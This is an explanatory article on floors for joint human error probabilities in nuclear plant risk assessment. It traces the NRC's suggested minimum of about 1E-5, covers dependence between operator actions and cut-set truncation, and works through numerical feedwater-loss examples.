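# Minimum joint human error probabilities: limits on the credit for several operator actions

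## What is a joint human error probability, and how can it become too small?

A joint human error probability (joint HEP) is the probability that a plant's operators fail at every one of several actions, any one of which would have stopped the accident. The term comes from nuclear power, where analysts estimate the risk of a reactor accident by multiplying the probabilities of the separate failures that would have to coincide. The product shrinks quickly as actions are added. For four actions that each fail once in a hundred tries, it is one in a hundred million, a figure that no record of human performance could confirm. US guidance since 2005 has therefore suggested a minimum of about one in a hundred thousand, unless the analyst can justify a lower value.

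### From an upset to core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines initiating events (upsets such as a pipe break or a loss of power) with equipment failures and human failures to estimate how often accidents occur. Analysts use operating experience to estimate the frequencies of these upsets and the failure rates of pumps and valves. Collecting such data is not feasible for the human failures of most interest, according to *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. Analysts instead use human reliability analysis, a family of models that use the time available, the clarity of the instruments, the training and similar factors to estimate how likely a crew is to fail. The models draw on limited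 simulator data and a good deal of expert judgment.

In a pressurized water reactor, water circulating through the core carries heat to the steam generators, where a separate supply of water, the feedwater, boils and takes the heat away. If the main feedwater pumps stop, the reactor shuts down, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and the steam generators will eventually boil dry. EPRI uses three operator responses to illustrate how a PRA might represent this situation. The crew can establish auxiliary feedwater from a backup system or recover the main feedwater. If neither works, it can start "feed-and-bleed" cooling, which means pumping water straight into the reactor's own cooling circuit and letting the heat out through a relief valve.

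Each response enters the PRA as a human failure event (HFE), an entry for operators failing to carry out a required action, and each HFE has a human error probability (HEP). Core damage follows only if all three fail. Because auxiliary feedwater normally starts by itself, the accident also requires a fault in the automatic start. The whole combination (feedwater lost, automatic start failed, three operator actions failed) is a cut set, a combination of events that together are enough to cause the accident. Its frequency is a product:

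frequency of the cut set = frequency of the initiating event × probability of the equipment failure × joint HEP

The first factor is a rate per year and the other two are probabilities, so their product is also a rate per year. A plant model contains a very large number of cut sets. The sum of their frequencies is roughly the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

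### What independence does to the product

Write H1, H2 and H3 for the three human failures in the order in which they occur. Their joint probability is

p(H1 and H2 and H3) = p(H1) × p(H2 given H1) × p(H3 given H1 and H2)

This is exact, but the conditional terms can be underestimated. Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) observe in *How to incorporate human failure event recovery into minimal cut set generation* that a later human failure usually depends positively on the earlier ones, so p(H2 given H1) is at least as large as p(H2) and often much larger. An analyst who assumes independence replaces each conditional term with the action's ordinary HEP. For three actions with an HEP of 0.01 each, a middling value for a response to an accident, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1E-6 in PRA notation.

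The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* in 2005. The report, usually cited as NUREG-1792, also cautions against multiplying three HEPs of 0.01 to get 0.000001 without checking whether the errors depend on one another. That passage concerns errors made before an accident, such as failing to restore equipment after a test. The HEPs in it are screening values, which analysts deliberately set high on a first pass to find out which events deserve detailed study. A parallel passage on the response to an accident gives the example of four HEPs of 0.1 multiplying to 0.0001. An HEP of 0.1 is high for a trained crew, so a pessimistic estimate for each action does not prevent the product from being small.

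The failures in the feedwater example can be linked because one crew handles all three responses, using the same instruments and related procedures, within a fairly short time. If the first response fails because the operators have misread what the plant is doing, they are still misreading it when they start the second. NRC tells analysts to look for such links, including the same crew members, closeness in time, shared cues and procedures, a common location, and an interpretation of events that carries over from one decision to the next. It also cites the Three Mile Island accident, where a relief valve path stayed open for a long time although new signs of the problem kept appearing and different people arrived in the control room.

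Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024), traces the concern about unrealistically small joint probabilities to WASH-1400, the first reactor safety study. Its analysts declined to treat human failures as independent for this reason.

### Putting numbers on dependence

Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely, or a shared cause makes both likely. Analysts commonly assign each later failure one of five levels of dependence on the failure before it. EPRI gives approximate conditional probabilities for these levels: zero (the action keeps its ordinary HEP), low (0.05), moderate (0.15), high (0.5) and complete (1).

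These round figures approximate formulas from a 1983 handbook, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Jung and colleagues give the conditional probability for low dependence as (1 + 19p)/20, where p is the action's ordinary HEP. At p = 0.01 this is 0.0595, which analysts round to 0.05. For high dependence, the probability is (1 + p)/2, or about 0.5 for any reliable action. The formulas are less well founded than they look, because THERP's rules originally covered successive tasks within one process and EPRI calls their basis obscure. In a newer NRC procedure, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts first identify pairs of actions that are plainly independent or completely dependent, then analyze only the remaining pairs further.

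Suppose now that the three feedwater actions each have an HEP of 0.01 and that each later failure has low dependence on the one before. The joint HEP is

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025, or 2.5E-5

which is 25 times the value under independence. Add a fourth action. NRC mentions one that analysts commonly credit when a plant has lost its normal means of injecting water: operators go out and connect the separate firewater system by hand. At low dependence the fourth action multiplies the product by another 0.05 and brings it to 1.25E-6. (The unrounded figure of 0.0595 gives 3.5E-5 for three actions and 2.1E-6 for four, so the rounding changes little.)

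The low-dependence formula can never give less than 1/20, however reliable the later action is. This limit slows the decline in the joint HEP, but each further action still divides it by about 20, so the joint HEP can become arbitrarily small if a cut set contains enough actions. Some cut sets do contain many actions. Jung and colleagues report a range of one to ten HFEs per cut set in a typical assessment.

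### The floor

A floor is a minimum joint HEP that the analyst uses in place of any lower calculated value:

joint HEP used = the larger of the calculated joint HEP and the minimum

With a floor of 1E-5, the three-action product of 2.5E-5 does not change. The four-action product of 1.25E-6 is below the floor, so the analyst replaces it with 1E-5, eight times the calculated value. The table extends the example one step in each direction, with a human error probability of 0.01 for every action.

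| Actions in the cut set | Independent | Low dependence | Low dependence, floor of 1E-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1E-4 | 5E-4 | 5E-4 |
| 3 | 1E-6 | 2.5E-5 | 2.5E-5 |
| 4 | 1E-8 | 1.25E-6 | 1E-5 |
| 5 | 1E-10 | 6.25E-8 | 1E-5 |

A floor on the joint probability of failure limits how much credit analysts can take for operators' actions, that is, how far those actions can lower the estimated frequency of an accident. Without a floor, the four actions would cut the estimated frequency of this sequence by a factor of 800,000. With the floor, any number of actions can cut it by at most a factor of 100,000. The floor reduces the credit for the last actions in the series. Connecting the firewater system would have lowered the joint probability by a factor of 20, but with the floor the reduction is only a factor of 2.5, from 2.5E-5 to 1E-5, and a fifth action would not lower the probability further.

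EPRI says its feedwater example is for illustration, since no method is likely to yield probabilities below a suggested minimum for that function. But combinations of four operator failures do appear in working models. One plant's model in an informal EPRI survey included a sequence in which operators fail to refill the tank that feeds the auxiliary system within about 12 hours, fail to line up another water source for it, fail to start feed-and-bleed cooling, and fail to open certain valves on the charging pumps.

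A floor also does not make up for a missing dependence analysis. If an analyst wrongly treats the three feedwater failures as independent, the floor raises the result from 1E-6 to 1E-5, still well below the 2.5E-5 that low dependence would give. If the true dependence is high, the joint HEP is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5E-3, and the floor is too low by a factor of 250. The analyst should apply the floor after accounting for the links that the model can represent, to allow for causes of joint failure that the model leaves out.

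### How a sequence drops out of the results

A joint HEP that is too small can understate a cut set's frequency so much that the cut set drops out of the results. A full plant model generates more cut sets than software can handle, so analysts set a cutoff frequency and discard every cut set below it, a step called truncation. They lower the cutoff by factors of ten until another step adds less than 5 percent to the total risk. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) gives 1E-12 per year as an example of a cutoff that meets this criterion.

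Truncation is harmless as long as the discarded cut sets really are negligible. But the software usually truncates first, and the analyst corrects for dependence afterwards, in the cut sets that remain. Jung and colleagues put the danger as an inequality. With the human part reduced to two failures, it reads:

(rest of the cut set) × p(H1) × p(H2) < cutoff < (rest of the cut set) × p(H1 and H2)

Any cut set that satisfies this condition belongs in the results but is missing. In the feedwater case, assume for illustration that the plant loses main feedwater once in ten years and that the automatic start of the backup fails once in ten thousand demands. Together, these two events have a frequency of 0.1 × 0.0001 = 1E-5 per year. Four independent operator failures, each with a probability of 0.01, contribute a factor of 1E-8. This brings the cut set to 1E-13 per year, so a cutoff of 1E-12 deletes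 it. With low dependence between the operator failures, the cut set would have come to 1.25E-11 per year and stayed in the results.

A cut set of that size hardly matters to the total. The gap can be far wider. Grobbelaar and colleagues give an example of three actions with HEPs of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01, whose product is 1E-8. With conditional probabilities of 0.5 for the second action and 0.06 for the third, the joint HEP is 3E-4, which is 30,000 times larger. In the same illustrative cut set, the first value gives 1E-13 per year and the second 3E-9. In a small test model by Jung and colleagues, all sixteen cut sets have a calculated frequency of 1E-5 under independence, so any cutoff above 1E-5 removes them all. With dependence included, the cut set containing all four of the model's human failures has a frequency of 1.25E-3.

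Nobody is likely to notice the loss. Analysts search the surviving cut sets for combinations that need a dependence assessment, so they never assess the missing ones. A reviewer who reads the ranked results sees the same shortened list. NRC warns that whole accident sequences can vanish from a model in this way, and that the human actions and equipment failures in them then look less important than they are.

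The usual remedy is to solve the model once with every HEP for the accident response set to 1.0, so that no cut set drops out because of a low HEP. This takes a lot of computation. For a model with 89 HFEs, Grobbelaar and colleagues obtained 1,584,636 cut sets and 1,292 different combinations of human failures. A model with 160 HFEs could not be solved this way, so they lowered the HEPs to 0.1 and raised the cutoff to 1E-11, and still found 24,331 combinations.

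Even after a complete search, a cut set can still be lost, because the analyst must solve the model again with the joint HEPs from the dependence analysis. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, point out that a cut set found in the first run can vanish in the last one if the analyst has assumed independence without good grounds, or has split one task into so many small events that their product becomes unreasonably low. They say the floor was added to the guidance to keep potentially significant sequences from dropping out in this way. If the analyst applies a floor of 1E-5 to every combination the search finds, the four-action feedwater cut set stays at 1E-10 per year, a hundred times the cutoff, and a reviewer can find it and question it. Some cut sets will still fall below the cutoff. If the initiating event and the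 equipment failures together had a frequency of 1E-8 per year, the floor would leave the cut set at 1E-13 per year, and the analyst would be discarding it mainly because those events are so rare.

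## Where does the figure of one in a hundred thousand come from, and what supports it?

The figure comes from a short passage that NRC published in April 2005. In it, NRC suggested 1E-5 as a minimum, gave a heart attack as an example of what the models leave out, and cited no data for the number. Analysts had already been setting minimum values for single actions for years, also by judgment, and some of those values are close to 1E-5.

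### Limits on single actions

Some early methods of human reliability analysis treated time as the main variable. In these methods, the probability of failure falls as the time available grows relative to the time the crew needs, so an action with hours to spare can receive an extremely small HEP. According to EPRI, some PRAs used these values however low they were, while others set a minimum of 1E-4 for any single HFE. Many of the PRAs with a minimum were part of the Individual Plant Examinations, a program of the late 1980s and 1990s in which US plants searched for their own weak points at NRC's request. PRAs varied much more in how they treated combinations of HFEs, and analysts often did not consider dependence explicitly.

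A minimum of 1E-4 for each action barely limits the joint HEP of a combination. Four independent actions at that minimum have a joint HEP of 1E-16. With low dependence, and a conditional HEP of 0.05 for each later action, the joint HEP is still only 1.25E-8.

EPRI responded to the time-based results by adding a second model, the cause-based decision tree. Analysts use it to look for failure mechanisms that extra time would not necessarily prevent, such as the crew misreading a procedure step. EPRI says that when analysts use its methods properly, the HEP for a single action is rarely low enough to raise questions, so a separate minimum should seldom matter.

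Barry Kirwan, a British specialist in human reliability, used explicit limits that he called human performance limiting values. They later became part of NARA, a method for British nuclear plants. When a calculation gives a very low HEP, the analyst applies one of these values, chosen according to the conditions. The values allow for completeness uncertainty, which is uncertainty about causes of failure missing from the model. The NARA guidance refers to the human tasks within a cut set, which could suggest a joint limit, but EPRI reads the values as limits on each function separately, not on a group of different tasks.

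The French method MERMOS handles the same uncertainty by adding a term. Analysts describe the scenarios in which a crew would fail at a task, estimate the probability of each, and add a residual for scenarios that nobody has thought of:

HEP = sum of the probabilities of the identified failure scenarios + residual probability

EPRI reports that the residual is between 1E-4 and 1E-5 in practice. Suppose a residual of 5E-5 is added to the total for the identified scenarios. If that total is 3E-4, the HEP is 3.5E-4, and if it is only 1E-7, the HEP is 5.01E-5. With a minimum of 5E-5 instead, the two HEPs would be 3E-4 and 5E-5. The two approaches give almost the same answer when the calculated value is very low, and differ most, by a factor of two, when it equals the minimum. Adding is easier to defend in principle, because the causes nobody has thought of do not disappear when the known causes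 become more likely.

In SPAR-H, a method developed for NRC's own plant models, the analyst multiplies a fixed base probability by set factors for conditions such as the time available and the crew's training. The result has a lower limit because the favorable factors can reduce the base value only so far. EPRI puts this limit at 1.25E-5, based on the part of the task in which the crew diagnoses the problem.

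A value around 1E-5 can also be too high for a single action. EPRI's example is a boiling water reactor that has lost its main condenser and sends the heat from its fuel into a large pool of water instead. In many such accidents, the crew has tens of hours to start cooling the pool, and analysts typically calculate an HEP of about 1E-5 for failing to do so. EPRI argues that the true value could well be lower, since the action is simple and the crew trains for it, has time to correct mistakes and can call on plenty of help. Because there are several ways to cool the pool, equipment failures are unlikely to prevent cooling, so the operators' failure can be a significant part of the calculated CDF.

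This example also matters for combinations, because a joint failure can never be more likely than the least likely failure in it. If the true HEP for cooling the pool is 1E-6, any combination that includes this action has a joint HEP of 1E-6 or less, so a joint minimum of 1E-5 would overstate it at least tenfold. If the true HEP is 1E-5, the minimum allows no credit for a second action.

### The passage in NUREG-1792

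NRC wrote its 2005 report for people who perform or review human reliability analyses. It based the report's good practices on its own experience and that of its contractors. NRC says the practices are not a standard and that an analysis need not follow all of them. The report mainly covers the process of analysis, and NRC left human reliability data for a second phase.

NRC gives the joint minimum in its advice on dependence between actions in the response to an accident. The minimum applies "unless otherwise justified", after analysts have judged how strong the dependence is. The joint probability of all the HFEs in a cut set should not be less than a justified value. NRC suggests a minimum of about 0.00001, and adds that the value may need to be higher, depending on the HEPs of the individual actions.

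In this passage, NRC requires the analyst to justify the value but only suggests the number, which is approximate. It does not describe what would justify a lower value, which left that question to later reviews of individual plants.

NRC's reason for the minimum is that analysts do not usually treat every way in which several actions could fail together, and that it is hard to defend the claim that the untreated ones cannot occur. NRC gives the example of "random events such as even a heart attack". An analyst who uses a joint HEP of 1E-8 is in effect claiming that all the untreated causes together have a probability below 1E-8, and nobody has evidence for that. The same objection applies to 1E-6 and 1E-5, so the argument is a good reason to have some minimum but does not lead to any particular number.

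The guidance on dependence gives an idea of when the value would need to be higher. NRC expects low to moderate dependence to make a later action's HEP 3 to 10 times as high as it would be if the action were independent. With three actions at 0.01 each, the joint HEP is then between

0.01 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 9E-6 and 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1E-4

If three actions each have an error probability of 0.1, even the smaller factor gives a joint probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9E-3, which is 900 times the suggested minimum of 1E-5. An analyst who used 1E-5 for these actions because it is the minimum would be misusing the guidance.

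### How the number changed during drafting

The result for three actions at 0.01 is close to a range that NRC gives in the same report, although NRC does not derive the range this way. In the summary table near the front, NRC states that the joint HEP should not fall below "the range of ~0.0001 to 0.00001". NRC does not call this a suggestion there or mention justified exceptions. Someone who used only the table could therefore take the minimum to be up to ten times higher than in the main text, and more binding.

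The table seems to have kept the wording of an earlier draft. In March 2004, Jain sent that draft to members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises NRC, in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees* (2004). Like the table, the draft's main text gives the range of 0.0001 to 0.00001, and it already uses the heart attack as its example. The version that NRC issued for public comment in July 2004 gives only the lower end of the range in the main text but still gives both ends in the table. NRC does not explain the change at that point in the text. The final report has the same mismatch.

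A minimum of 1E-5 leaves the joint human error probability of 2.5E-5 for the three feedwater actions unchanged, while a minimum of 1E-4 would quadruple it.

The wording of the minimum hardly changed during the public comment period. "Unless justified otherwise" in the July version became "unless otherwise justified" in the final one, and the sentence about the heart attack stayed the same. In its summary of the comments, NRC reports that very few disagreed with any of the good practices, and it lists no objection to the joint minimum. Some commenters worried that the practices would in effect become requirements, and two thought that the authors' experience was too closely tied to NRC.

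Other commenters wanted more use of data, including operating experience and simulator research. In 2005 NRC agreed that better data would be among the best ways to improve human reliability analysis, but it considered the tools for using such data inadequate, especially for quantitative work. It thought it premature to recommend the data for estimating HEPs, even those of single actions. A joint minimum would have needed far more data than a single-action HEP.

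### Why the value for errors before an accident is so much higher

NRC also gives a joint minimum of 0.005 in the same report for errors people make before an accident. It applies only to the first pass of the analysis, when analysts use deliberately high screening values.

NRC derives the 0.005 from 0.01, the lowest screening value it sets for one such error. It uses 0.01 because this is typical of the highest values in PRAs for routine work with familiar procedures and little stress. It then assumes high dependence, so that a second error follows the first with a probability of 0.5, which gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. For the response to an accident, NRC starts from 0.1 and obtains 0.05 in the same way. A third or fourth error does not lower either value.

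The table lists the values from the 2005 report by stage of the analysis. The joint minimum in the last row is the figure from the main text.

| | Errors before an accident | Errors in the response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| One error, first pass | At least 0.01 | Generally at least 0.1 |
| Several errors, first pass | At least 0.005 | Generally at least 0.05 |
| One error, detailed analysis | Typically 0.01 to 0.0001 | Typically 0.1 to 0.0001 |
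| Several errors, detailed analysis | No joint minimum | Suggested minimum of about 0.00001 |

The value of 0.005 is 500 times the floor of 0.00001, but the two apply at different stages. On the first pass, the joint value for the accident response is ten times the one for earlier errors, so the 500-fold difference does not mean that NRC expects maintenance workers to fail together more often than control room crews.

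For detailed analysis of errors made before an accident, NRC sets a lower limit only on single errors. It regards an HEP below the range of 0.0001 to 0.00001 as suspect unless the analyst can justify it. Such low values can result from taking credit for checks that would catch the error. NRC gives 0.1 as an example of the factor for one independent check, so an error with an HEP of 0.001 and three such checks would come to 1E-6. NRC warns that these reductions have a logical limit, and that two checks should not both receive credit if, for example, the people doing them rely on the same job aids and cues. Like a joint floor, the limit on single errors restrains this kind of multiplication.

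### Does anything besides judgment support 1E-5?

EPRI reviewed the basis for minimum values in 2010. The principal investigator was Gareth Parry, who had worked at NRC and whom NRC credits with several thorough reviews of the 2005 report. EPRI concludes that the existing approaches to single actions, including NARA, MERMOS and SPAR-H, reflect their developers' judgment and expectations, not objective evidence. It does not say the same of joint minimums, but it does say that there is no objective answer, and no consensus, on how much credit operator actions in general deserve. It then proposes a graded set of values as practical guidance.

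The 2011 guidance for SPAR-H bases a lower bound of 1E-5 on a cardiac death rate and on NUREG-1792. NUREG-1792 adds no new evidence, because its figure is itself a judgment. The death rate is empirical evidence, but an analyst has to convert it from a yearly rate into a probability for one accident.

Assume for illustration that one operator in a thousand dies suddenly of a heart attack each year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability that this happens to a given operator during a 12-hour response is

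0.001 × 12 / 8,760 = 1.4E-6

The response would have to last about 88 hours for the probability to reach 1E-5. In a crew of five, the probability that at least one member dies during the 12 hours is about 7E-6. The rest of the crew would then also have to fail. If they did so one time in ten, the joint probability from this cause would be about 7E-7, well below the suggested minimum. Including heart attacks that disable an operator without killing him or her would raise the result, but the example does not lead to 1E-5 without further assumptions. The figure makes more sense if the heart attack stands for a class of rare events, but then the death rate is little help in estimating their total probability.

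One argument for the figure is that it fits reasonably well with NRC's other values. NRC expects most single HEPs in the response to an accident to be between 0.1 and 0.0001. A joint minimum of 0.00001 therefore allows a series of actions by one crew to be one-tenth as likely to fail as the most reliable single action in that range. This seems plausible for actions that share people, instruments and procedures. But the single values also depend largely on judgment, so this consistency doesn't show that the numbers are right.

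The single values are also too imprecise to show which end of the early draft's range, 0.0001 or 0.00001, is the better minimum. The two ends differ by a factor of 10, and NRC says that the upper and lower bounds for one HEP typically differ by a factor of 10 to 100, or even more. Judgments this uncertain can still support a minimum somewhere in that region.

### What data could prove

Suppose that researchers tried to measure a joint HEP directly. In each trial a crew faces the same kind of accident and has the opportunity to take every action in the combination. The trial counts as a joint failure only if all the actions fail. If the joint HEP is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no joint failure in n trials is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

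(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p

For an upper bound of 1E-5, n is about 300,000. If a hundred reactors each had one suitable accident a year, it would take 3,000 years to collect that many trials. A training simulator that ran two-hour scenarios for 2,000 hours a year would need 300 years.

An NRC review of operator simulator examinations found 45 failures in 4,071 critical tasks, or about 1.1%, which is close to the value of 0.01 in the feedwater example. The review counted each task separately, so its result applies to the HEPs of single actions and does not give the probability that several tasks fail together. Even with no failures, 4,071 trials would have given an upper bound on the failure probability of only about 7E-4.

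Researchers could instead try to measure dependence and multiply the conditional probabilities. This takes fewer trials, but only those in which the first action fails are useful. If each of the 45 failures in the examinations had left the operators one more chance to correct the situation, and they had succeeded every time, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a second failure would be 6.4%. That is too high to confirm even low dependence, for which analysts use 5%. Confirming it would take 59 cases without a second failure.

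An experimenter could produce more cases by disabling the equipment for the first action, so that every crew has to go on to the second, but those crews would not have made a mistake. If the danger is that operators misread the state of the plant and carry that misreading into the next decision, the experiment removes the link it is supposed to measure.

It takes much less data to show that a calculated value is too low. One joint failure in 5,000 trials would put the 95% lower bound just above 1E-5, and an analyst could no longer defend a smaller value for that combination. With no joint failures, the upper bound would be 6E-4, so the trials would not show whether the true value is above or below 1E-5. A realistic amount of data can therefore reveal a serious underestimate but cannot justify a value below the floor.

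To get a larger total, researchers would have to pool trials from different plants, accidents and sets of actions. This would give them an average, but the floor applies to each combination separately. If 99 combinations had a joint HEP of almost zero and one had a joint HEP of 1E-3, the average would be about 1E-5. Using that average for every combination would understate the joint HEP of the dangerous one by a factor of 100.

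Operators in simulator trials also know that they are in an exercise and expect something to go wrong. If one of them had a heart attack, the instructors would stop the session, and it would probably not count as a trial. Even 300,000 successful sessions could therefore leave out the kind of event NRC used as its example.

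## How does a floor guard against dependence that the model leaves out?

A floor limits the joint HEP whatever causes the joint failure, so it applies even when the analyst has overlooked the cause. Presley and colleagues give three arguments for a floor: important sequences may vanish from the results, methods for assessing dependence vary in quality, and the models leave out some causes that could defeat several actions at once. A floor deals fairly well with the vanishing sequences, as the feedwater example showed. How much it helps with poor methods and missing causes depends on how strong the overlooked dependence is. A floor of 1E-5 is enough if the missing cause is an event with a probability of 1E-5 or less, but it can be far too low if crews sometimes work under conditions that make every action harder.

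### Why a very low value is hard to trust

EPRI points out that a given level of dependence leads to the same conditional probability whether the first action failed because the crew misunderstood the situation or because someone slipped in carrying out a step. Suppose a crew fails to establish auxiliary feedwater because it believes the steam generators are still full. The same belief would keep it from starting feed-and-bleed cooling. If the crew failed because someone turned the wrong switch, there is much less reason to expect the next action to fail too. An analyst who has chosen low dependence uses a conditional probability of 0.05 in both cases.

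Hamza finds that dependence modeling has progressed slowly since THERP, the 1983 handbook. The newer methods still adjust the probability of each human failure as a whole. A reviewer who sees a joint HEP of 1E-7 therefore cannot tell from the number whether the analyst had good evidence of independence or used a method that missed the dependence. If the low value has also removed the cut set from the results, the reviewer will not see that combination of failures to question it.

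### Causes that the models leave out

The accidents in a PRA are simplified. As Presley and colleagues describe them, a valve sticks fully open, never halfway, and equipment fails at the moment the plant needs it. The PRA leaves out faults that do not affect the course of the accident, even if they would distract the crew. It also assumes that the procedures suit the situation, the simulator behaves like the plant, and the crew is experienced and communicates well. These assumptions are reasonable for most accidents, but when one is wrong, it can be wrong for several actions at once.

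One such cause is a mistaken understanding of the plant shared by the whole crew. Operators who have misread the situation may dismiss readings that point to the right response. This could defeat several alternative ways of cooling the core. Presley and colleagues think a mistake that lasted through the whole accident would almost certainly have a serious hidden fault behind it, such as misleading instruments or a wrong procedure. EPRI also considers a lasting mistake unlikely, because emergency procedures require crews to reassess the plant and most accidents develop slowly enough to allow this.

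Hidden faults include design errors, defects that staff know about but have not marked, and training on a scenario that differs slightly from the real one. Such a fault can mislead every operator who relies on the same display or procedure, including someone who arrives later to check.

Distraction affects actions that otherwise have little in common. Presley and colleagues cite organizational research on a tipping point where interruptions arrive faster than people can deal with them. In one event they cite, a worker bumped into a breaker and cut the power to some of the instruments, which complicated the response to a separate problem. Illness and injury can have a similar effect, because the other operators have to look after a colleague while they run the plant. NRC's example is a heart attack, but strokes, seizures and workplace violence also belong in this group.

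Many of these problems have organizational causes, such as poor maintenance, unenforced standards, or a tight schedule that draws staff away from a developing fault. NRC's *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Industry* states that probabilistic safety analysis, another name for PRA, cannot model how such factors affect the frequency of unsafe acts or the probability of hidden errors.

These causes are all known, but analysts lack a good way to estimate how often they occur and how many actions they would defeat. EPRI describes a minimum value mainly as a placeholder for causes that nobody has thought of. Both kinds of cause belong to completeness uncertainty. If researchers could estimate the effect of distraction, analysts could add it to the model and lower the floor accordingly. They could never do this for every cause, because they cannot list the ones they have not imagined.

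### What reviews of real events found

Presley and colleagues support their list with interim results from a review of operating events that the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory carried out for NRC. According to NRC's transcript of a March 2000 meeting with its safety advisers, the laboratory had by then examined 35 events and found significant human involvement in 24. An event typically contained 6 to 12 small failures. Latent errors, which people make beforehand and which have no visible effect until the event, outnumbered active errors by about four to one. Active errors set off the event or occur during the response.

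The final results appeared in 2002 in NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*. The laboratory reviewed 48 events, mostly from 1992 to 1997, and found that human performance played a role in 37. It counted 270 errors in those 37, 220 latent and 50 active, for an average of 7.3 per event. A few events with 20 or more errors raise that average, and only half of the events had five or more. A typical event therefore had somewhat fewer errors than the interim range of 6 to 12.

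The January 1996 event at the Wolf Creek plant shows most clearly how errors can be linked. Fine ice crystals, or frazil ice, built up at the cooling water intake and threatened the supply to the plant's safety systems. The lines meant to warm the intake were too small. Engineers had assumed, without rigorously testing the assumption, that such icing could not occur there, although the Army Corps of Engineers had warned about it. Operators worked from specifications that contained this assumption, and they failed to recognize the ice. The laboratory traced the initiating event and 12 of the failures in its risk model to seven human errors. It estimated the event's probability of core damage at 5.2E-3, the highest in the sample.

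Fourteen of the 50 active errors were failures of command and control. When river grass clogged the cooling water intake at the Salem plant in 1994, a supervisor gave vague instructions for controlling the reactor, and an operator left the control panel while the reactor was unstable. Two supervisors and six other people were in constant contact with the control room, which added to the disruption. One of NRC's advisers remarked that crews train for this kind of coordination, and asked why it fails on certain days.

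These reviews show how shared causes arise, but they do not give a joint HEP. The laboratory chose significant events in which human performance mattered, and it did not count the occasions on which similar errors did no harm. The operators also ended every event successfully, so the 37 events include no case in which all the available actions failed. A large number of errors does not prove dependence either, because a plant offers thousands of opportunities for small mistakes. People had made most of the errors before the event, whereas the floor applies to operators' actions afterwards. Wolf Creek is useful evidence because it shows an old engineering error making a later operator error more likely.

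### A cause that defeats every action

The simplest way to represent a missing cause is to assume that it defeats all the actions at once. Let q be the probability that this happens. When it does not happen, assume that the actions fail independently with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn. The joint probability is then

joint HEP = q + (1 − q) × p1 × p2 × … × pn

With q = 1E-5 and three actions that each have an HEP of 0.01, the joint HEP is

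0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011, or 1.1E-5

A fourth action with the same HEP lowers the joint HEP to about 1.001E-5, a reduction of only 9 percent. If the actions were independent, the fourth would have made joint failure a hundred times less likely. Further actions barely lower the joint HEP because it can never fall below q, so an analyst who sets a floor is in effect estimating q.

Data on single actions would not reveal such a cause. The cause raises the probability that any one action fails from 0.01 to 0.0100099, a relative increase of about 0.1%, but it makes the joint failure of three actions 11 times as likely. Even excellent data on how often operators fail at individual tasks are therefore weak evidence for a very low joint HEP.

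If the plant halved q to 5E-6 and kept its three actions, the formula would give a joint HEP of about 6E-6, well below what the fourth action achieves. Presley and colleagues list features that could reduce q, including independent cues, long periods with few interruptions, and a fresh look by people such as the next shift or a technical support center. A fixed floor of 1E-5 gives no credit for these features, because the analyst would report the same joint HEP before and after the improvement.

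### Conditions that make every action harder

A shared cause can make several failures more likely without making any of them certain. An accident can begin at any time, so human reliability models treat an HEP as an average over crews, times of day and other incidental conditions at the plant. Presley and colleagues observe that if the models included every factor that affects performance, that should in principle account for dependence. In practice each model includes only some of them. The rest vary from one accident to the next, and they affect several actions in the same accident. At the 2000 meeting Bonaca, another NRC adviser, made a similar point about Salem, that crews vary in ability and a weaker one may be on duty when several other problems coincide.

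A numerical illustration shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1% of situations are bad ones, in which each action fails with a probability of 0.3, and that the average HEP is still 0.01. In the other 99% of situations, the HEP must then be

(0.01 − 0.01 × 0.3) / 0.99 = 0.00707

Assume also that the actions fail independently once the situation is given. The probability that three actions all fail is

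0.01 × 0.3³ + 0.99 × 0.00707³ = 0.00027, or 2.7E-4

An analyst who multiplied the three average HEPs would get 1E-6, which is 270 times too low. Nearly all of the joint probability comes from the bad situations, which make up only 1% of the total but account for 30% of the cases in which the first action fails and about 95% of those in which the first two fail. Each failure makes it more likely that the crew is in a bad situation, and therefore more likely that the next action will fail too.

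The general rule is that the mean of a power is at least as large as the power of the mean. If P is the failure probability in a randomly chosen situation, then for n actions

mean of Pⁿ ≥ (mean of P)ⁿ

For two or more actions, the two sides are equal only if P is the same in every situation. With two actions, the difference is the variance of P. The rule assumes all the actions have the same P. If their probabilities differ but rise and fall together, the joint probability is still higher than the product of the averages. It can be lower if the conditions that hinder one action make another easier, but fatigue, confusion and distraction are likely to hinder them all. Researchers have tested the same effect on separately written computer programs, where failures are easier to count.

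The table compares the three assumptions. The average HEP is 0.01 throughout, apart from the negligible increase that the shared cause adds.

| Actions | Independent | Shared cause, q = 1E-5 | Bad conditions in 1% of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1E-4 | 1.1E-4 | 9.5E-4 |
| 3 | 1E-6 | 1.1E-5 | 2.7E-4 |
| 4 | 1E-8 | 1.001E-5 | 8.1E-5 |
| 5 | 1E-10 | 1E-5 | 2.4E-5 |
| 6 | 1E-12 | 1E-5 | 7.3E-6 |

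When conditions vary, each extra action still lowers the joint HEP, but by much less than expected from its average HEP. After the first few actions, each one multiplies the joint HEP by about 0.3, the failure probability in a bad situation. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply by 0.01 instead.

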